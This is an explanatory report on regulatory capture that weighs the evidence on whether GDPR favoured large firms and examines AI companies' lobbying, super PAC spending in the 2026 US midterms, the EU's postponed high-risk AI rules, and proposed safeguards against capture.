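*A Report Card on the Impact of Europe’s Privacy Regulation (GDPR)*, a review in the George Mason law journal, quotes Garrett Johnson's summary that economists have "largely—though not universally—documented harms to firms". Johnson adds that they have found some objective improvements in privacy. The benefits are harder to value in money than the costs, so a list of economic studies will tend to make the law look worse than it is. *GDPR* (2025), a paper by CNIL, the French data protection authority, describes the academic debate as still "intense".

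### Fines and limits on Google and Meta

The law's supporters can point out that regulators have used it against the companies it supposedly helped. Janßen and colleagues count more than €1.6 billion in fines by April 2022, including €225 million against WhatsApp, which Meta owns. France fined Google €100 million in 2020 and €150 million in January 2022 over cookies, and fined Facebook €60 million. Johnson and colleagues call these GDPR penalties, but *Google's Chrome Antitrust Paradox* (2024) attributes the €150 million fine to an older EU law on electronic privacy.

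Larger penalties followed in 2023, when Ireland's regulator fined Meta €390 million over its legal grounds for personalised advertising and €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Together the fines came to a little over 1% of Meta's revenue that year. Meta later began asking European users to either accept personalised advertising or pay for a version without it.

A fine doesn't help the small vendors that lost customers in 2018, and a company as profitable as Meta can afford it. Limits on how Meta may use data matter more for competition because they reduce the advantage it gets from having so much data. These limits came years after the period that most of the competition studies cover, so those studies can't show whether the law still favours large companies once regulators enforce it against them.

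Enforcement was slow partly because regulators lacked resources. In a 2020 survey, 21 of 30 national authorities said they did not have enough staff, money or technical means. In cross-border cases, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European base takes the lead. For Google and Facebook, that country is Ireland. A company could choose its base to get a lenient regulator, which would be a form of capture that weakens regulation. But Ireland's regulator has since imposed some of the largest fines.

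### A gain is not proof of capture

Facebook lobbied against GDPR for years and praised it only after it had passed. If the law then helped Facebook, it did so against the company's wishes. The European Commission didn't plan for the market to become more concentrated either, and in 2012 it had predicted that the law would encourage competition. The concentration required no lobbying, because it came from thousands of websites that each decided a large vendor was the safer choice.

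So a measured rise in concentration does not prove capture. It isn't even good evidence that the large firms were better off than before, because a firm's share can rise while it loses business. Suppose Google has 300 of the 1,000 contracts between websites and vendors. If it loses 5% of them and everyone else loses 20%, Google's share rises from 30% to about 34%, but it has 15 fewer contracts. Something like this happened to Facebook in 2018. Its share of all links rose slightly, while the proportion of websites that used it fell from 49.8% to 45.0%. Google or Facebook might still have gained if less competition let them charge more, but neither website study had data on prices.

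A company's later praise for the law is also weak evidence that it wanted the law in the first place. Suppose a company has spent $100 million to comply in Europe and could extend the same systems to the United States for another $10 million, while an American competitor of the same size would have to start from nothing. The first company could sensibly oppose the law in Brussels and recommend it in Washington three years later without having changed its mind about privacy. It can't recover the $100 million, and an American version of the law would now cost it less than it would cost its competitor. Support before legislators had settled the text would be stronger evidence, because the company could still have avoided its own compliance costs at that stage.

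Not all large firms praise the law. In 2025 Amazon sponsored a study by the economists Francesco Decarolis and Cristiana Firullo, which found that GDPR had cut small companies' profits and reduced venture investment, according to MLex's *GDPR needs 'risk-based' changes to combat heavy economic burden, study finds* (2025). Amazon used the study to call for reform, including simpler certification for small firms. The sponsorship is a reason to read the study carefully, though its main findings agree with independent work. If GDPR were valuable to Amazon as a barrier against newcomers, the company would have little reason to pay for research that criticises the law for harming small firms.

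### How far this applies to AI laws

GDPR's main duties apply to companies of every size, whereas the AI laws of California and New York exempt smaller developers from most duties. Those laws therefore mostly avoid the most direct way GDPR hurt small firms, which was making them pay for lawyers and paperwork. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends the same structure for privacy law and cites India, whose data protection act reserves the heaviest duties for companies that the government designates as significant.

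An exemption might not stop customers from choosing the largest supplier because it seems safest. Websites did this under GDPR because they could be liable for what their vendors did. The American frontier laws put duties only on developers, so a bank that chooses a small developer takes on no new liability under them. The EU's AI Act is closer to GDPR because it also puts duties on businesses that use AI for high-risk purposes such as hiring. An employer with these duties may well choose a famous company's hiring tool, even if a start-up's is just as good.

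Like GDPR, the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models cover all providers and cap fines at a fixed sum or a share of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under GDPR, a company with €10 million in revenue could in theory owe €20 million, twice its annual revenue, while Google could owe at most 4% of its own. Regulators would rarely fine a small company that much, but the investors who withdrew from European start-ups in 2018 did so before regulators had fined any web technology company.

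Johnson and colleagues also found that websites with few European visitors cut more vendors than those with mostly European visitors. They suggest this is because the maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue, so a site with little business in Europe risked as much as one that earned all its money there. An American AI developer with few European customers would face the same risk, and the easiest way to avoid it would be not to sell in Europe. That would leave Europeans with fewer suppliers, even if the law cost the remaining ones very little.

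Fear of an unclear law probably did some of the damage that economists attribute to GDPR. In 2018 companies did not know how regulators would calculate fines or when a foreign website counted as targeting Europeans. An AI law that applies only above a revenue threshold should frighten fewer investors, because a start-up can usually tell whether it is below the threshold. The benefit depends on investors believing that the threshold will stay where it is, since they hope the start-up will grow past it.

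## What interviews, coded news reports and spending records show

Interviews, coded news reports and spending records are better evidence of what companies tried to get from governments than studies of competition are, because a company can gain from a rule it fought. For AI, most of this evidence concerns attempts to prevent or weaken rules, and much less of it suggests that companies sought rules that would keep out rivals.

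### Seventeen interviews

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They found the experts through employers, published lists, web searches and personal referrals, and tried to include people with different politics. Two interviews were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, including four in Europe.

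The interviewer showed the experts a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI at the time. They named these six most often.

| Channel | Interviews | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose an "AI arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university labs that can't afford their own computing power |
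| Information management | 9 | OpenAI disclosing less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models |
| Status | 7 | Claiming that only the people who build AI understand it |
| Media capture | 7 | Paid articles and events held jointly with news outlets |

Only four experts thought donations and gifts were already important, but the interviews took place more than a year before the first big AI super PAC formed.

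Agenda-setting can be technical. The former congressional staffer said companies like to argue over engineering details, and compared this to debating the military about its own statistics. A researcher at a technical organisation thought the strongest influence was the impression that an industry agrees, because governments tend to defer to apparent consensus. Trade associations can create that impression, and two of the European experts said large companies may have more control than small ones over what the associations say.

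Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak AI regulation or none. Some also worried about lopsided regulation. An AI ethics researcher said that the focus on text and image generators lets uses of AI in policing, surveillance and war be ignored.

Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said AI developers weren't yet trying to use regulation to keep out competitors because they hadn't managed to commercialise their products. That reason is clearly out of date. The other, an economist, said regulatory barriers to entry don't matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. This is still a good argument about the most capable models, but it doesn't apply to companies that train cheaper ones.

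The study is weaker evidence against the entry-barrier theory than it appears from these numbers. None of the interviewees is listed as working for a start-up, and start-ups would be the first to notice a barrier. More than half worked for civil society groups, which often argue for stronger rules and would worry most about weak ones. Counting how many experts mentioned a channel also doesn't measure how much that channel changed any law.

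Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US AI policy. They also named 14 goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to providing legal certainty, so they might well have disagreed about whether a particular law was captured.

Wei and colleagues add that many companies that publicly support AI regulation support it much less in private. They cite two press reports, one of which is Perrigo's story about OpenAI's lobbying on the EU's AI Act, so their claim is only partly independent of that episode.

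### A hundred news articles

Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, influence over other companies, evasion of the law, and influence over research and public debate. Two researchers then separately read each of 100 news articles and marked the mechanisms they found.

Influence over research and public debate was the most common category among the 249 instances found. Evasion of the law came next. In most of those cases, companies ignored copyright, privacy, antitrust or labour law, or interpreted it to suit themselves.

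In 49 of the articles, the researchers also found arguments that they thought served to justify capture. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15). Appeals to the national interest came third, and 12 articles mentioned competitiveness. Seven contained the complaint that rules are unclear or inconsistent, which OpenAI has made about state AI laws.

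These totals depend heavily on how the articles were chosen. Researchers shared 25 of them in a private discussion forum, and the other 75 were Reuters stories published around the time of three AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the forum but only 3% of those from Reuters. Reuters may have had little reason to mention lobbying in a story about a summit.

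The coding also required a lot of judgement. Before discussing their answers, the two readers marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles, agreed in part on 44, and had no mechanisms in common on 35. They settled the differences by discussion and dropped the cases they couldn't agree on. This procedure is reasonable, but another team could easily have reached different totals.

Some of the mechanisms also differ greatly from regulatory capture in the usual sense. A company that trains a model on pirated books may be breaking copyright law, but it hasn't captured a regulator unless it also influenced the decision not to enforce that law. An argument can also serve a company's interests and still be correct. Labelling the claim that rules stifle innovation as a narrative doesn't test whether it's true, and rules do sometimes stifle innovation, as the fall in venture investment after GDPR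 suggests.

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't show whether any mechanism affected a regulation. They still conclude that policymakers should treat capture by AI companies as an emergency. They may be right, but their counts aren't enough to establish that capture is an emergency.

### The EU postpones its rules for high-risk AI

The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring software, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The proposal was part of a package to simplify the EU's digital laws.

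Several of the mechanisms that Birhane and colleagues list seem to fit. One is a government's adoption of an industry's framing, and they write that the Commission had "uncritically adopted" the industry's call to simplify the act before it was fully in force. They classify "simplification" as part of the red-tape argument, which they say tends to precede open calls for deregulation. By October 2025, they note in a summary of their work, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had moved from calling for simplification to calling for deregulation. Companies also had plenty of access to the Commission. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that 77% of the registered meetings that senior Commission members held on AI in 2023 were with the industry.

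But the Commission also had a practical reason for the delay. The technical standards that were supposed to tell companies how to comply were late, so it might have postponed the rules even without lobbying.

The delay would look much more like capture if companies themselves had held up the standards. An expert at an EU think tank told Wei and colleagues that some companies could be intentionally delaying or disrupting the standards bodies' work, but no other interviewee raised this. The best way to check would be to read the standards committees' drafts and minutes, since news stories seldom cover them. The Reuters articles that Birhane and colleagues coded also end in March 2025, eight months before the proposal.

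A postponement helps small sellers of hiring software as well as large ones, so it is not an entry barrier. If companies caused the postponement, it is an example of capture that weakens regulation. The public's loss is uncertain. A job applicant rejected by a biased tool in early 2027 would have had more protection under the original timetable, but perhaps not much more if nobody had yet settled how to test such tools for bias.

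### Letters to regulators

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* uses companies' own public comments. Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They removed copies from mass campaigns and the shortest comments, most of which came from individuals. Businesses sent 709 of the remaining 2,664, more than any other group.

In their comments, businesses mostly cited websites. For every 100 websites, they cited about 17 research articles and 6 legal sources. Universities cited research at about eight times the rate businesses did. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as the businesses did. Tran and colleagues see this as a division of labour, with companies making informal arguments and their associations making the legal ones.

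Tran and colleagues also found that more than half of the 779 commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 55% of these citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups and ten were businesses, so if a few organisations are filling the record with their own evidence, they are not all companies.

Businesses may still have an information advantage, because much of what an AI company knows about its models is unpublished and can't be cited. In nine of the interviews Wei and colleagues conducted, interviewees raised the concern that companies withhold information. A comment that cites few sources is consistent with companies doing so.

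### Lobbying and the super PACs

US companies must disclose what they spend on federal lobbying. Meta reported $24.4 million for 2024. OpenAI reported $1.76 million, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. Wei and colleagues cite a count by the campaign group Public Citizen, which found that the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% in 2023 and that industry had hired 85% of them.

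The AI companies' lobbying budgets are small compared with what the industry's donors put into the 2026 midterm elections. Two networks of super PACs did most of the election spending. The first, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) says the super PACs on its side aim to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push them. The second, Public First, started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future.

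| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, with a national law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Dario Amodei ($1 million); Anthropic gave $40 million to an associated nonprofit |
| Alex Bores's primary in New York | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

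Anthropic gave $20 million to the nonprofit Public First Action in February and announced another $20 million in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the use of the money for elections. If that condition covers both gifts, other donors must have paid for nearly all of the $15 million that Public First spent on Bores. But a group that receives $40 million for its other work can raise money for elections more easily, so the condition doesn't completely separate Anthropic's gifts from election spending.

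By early 2026 Meta had committed about $65 million to its own political committees for state elections, including $20 million for California. The largest, the American Technology Excellence Project, supports candidates who favour the AI industry. It also supports putting parents in charge of the apps their children use, which is how Meta describes its app-store bills.

### What the money bought

AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. More than a quarter of it went into the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where the candidates included Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act.

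Bores lost, though Public First had spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future kept one advocate of regulation out of Congress but probably got another in his place. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes Bores as later telling The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". State legislators considering an AI bill might still worry that writing one would attract similar spending against them, and deterring them may have been its main purpose.

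The networks then became much more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Democrats won control of Congress. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that voters' opposition to AI data centres helped decide key races.

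Counting winners is a poor way to judge these groups, because a donation to a candidate who is certain to win can't change the result, though it may buy some goodwill. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, gives the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which observers say was the model for the AI groups. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92%. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

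Nobody has a complete count of how much each side spent. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, found that pro-AI groups had spent over $29 million directly on candidates, while AI-sceptic groups had spent almost $10 million on attacks. These figures leave out nonprofits that don't disclose their donors, and a group that opposes data centres may have no view on safety audits. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of The Intercept's analysis. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

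On the available figures, the side that wants less regulation had roughly three times as much money as the side that wants stronger rules. Leading the Future began with about $100 million and Meta committed $65 million, for a total of about $165 million. Anthropic's $40 million and the $15 million spent on Bores, both for stronger rules, come to $55 million. Counting Public First's other spending, which is not known, would lower the ratio. Some of Meta's money also supports age checks, which are a form of regulation.

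Neither side's aims fit the entry-barrier theory well. Leading the Future's donors want fewer rules, and Andreessen and Horowitz run a firm that invests in start-ups. Anthropic funds a campaign for more rules, but its motives are disputed, and the state laws it has endorsed exempt small developers from most duties. The spending is better evidence of attempts at the kind of capture that weakens regulation.

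So far those attempts have had little success in Congress, where Representative Trahan dropped the FRONTIER Act's override of state laws about two weeks after the election. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, and a candidate in a safe seat who accepted its help may still vote the way it wants.

### Safeguards

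Wei and colleagues suggest a remedy for most of the channels their experts named, and describe the list as preliminary.

- Governments should have their own technical experts and computing power, so that they depend less on what companies tell them. In the United States, this would include full funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency.
- Universities, think tanks and auditors should have sources of money other than AI companies.
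- Officials and companies should disclose more of their meetings, dinners and gifts.
- Ethics offices should enforce stricter limits on the jobs officials take after leaving government.
- Consumer and civil society groups should be involved before anyone drafts a bill.

Strict limits on the jobs officials can take after leaving office make it harder for a government to hire people who understand AI, and longer consultation delays laws on a subject that changes every few months.

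Most of the experts doubted that transparency would be enough, and one thought that disclosing lobbyists' meetings would help only slightly. Another disagreed and pointed to two strictly enforced US laws that require lobbyists and agents of foreign governments to register. The sceptics are probably right about agenda-setting, because it can happen years before there is a bill to lobby on. Many interviewees thought there was no practical remedy for cultural capture, in which officials favour an industry because they admire its leaders or share their background.

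In a chapter on insurance in Carpenter and Moss's book, Daniel Schwarcz examined American programmes that appoint or pay consumer advocates to take part in regulation, and concluded that the programmes had made regulation serve consumers better. This is the most encouraging case for AI, because such advocates address the imbalance between industry and the public that Stigler described. They would need to understand the technology as well as the companies' staff do, which would be expensive.

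In his own chapter, Carpenter argues that the Food and Drug Administration's scientific reputation gave it some independence from the drug companies, though they still influenced it. A new AI regulator would need years to earn such a reputation.

Christopher Carrigan's chapter is about the agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill. Carrigan puts more weight on the agency's conflicting jobs of collecting revenue from drilling and making it safe than on capture, which many people blamed for the spill. Congress could soon create a similar conflict, since the main federal AI bills would put their regulator in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business.

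Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz recommend having a central White House office review agencies' decisions, because an office that deals with every industry is harder for any one of them to capture. That is plausible for career staff, but a president can also appoint advisers with ties to the industry, such as the venture capitalist David Sacks.

These chapters cover individual agencies, and an agency that resisted pressure may have done so for reasons other than the safeguard. None tested a safeguard on an AI regulator. Among the measures Wei and colleagues propose, early access for outside groups has the most direct support. Tran and colleagues found that such groups supply evidence when agencies ask for comments, but it is unknown whether agencies act on it.

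Public pressure has a mixed record. Birhane and colleagues admit that campaigns against tobacco, drug and oil companies have often fallen short. They also cite a review of climate activism, which found strong evidence that activism can shift public opinion, and moderate evidence that it can influence voting.

In the November 2026 midterms, when Graham lost in South Carolina, voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Many voters had clearly noticed what the industry gets from the government, which Stigler's theory assumes most voters won't do. But anger about data centres doesn't help a legislator decide what a safety audit should test, and the companies still have most of the expertise on questions like that.
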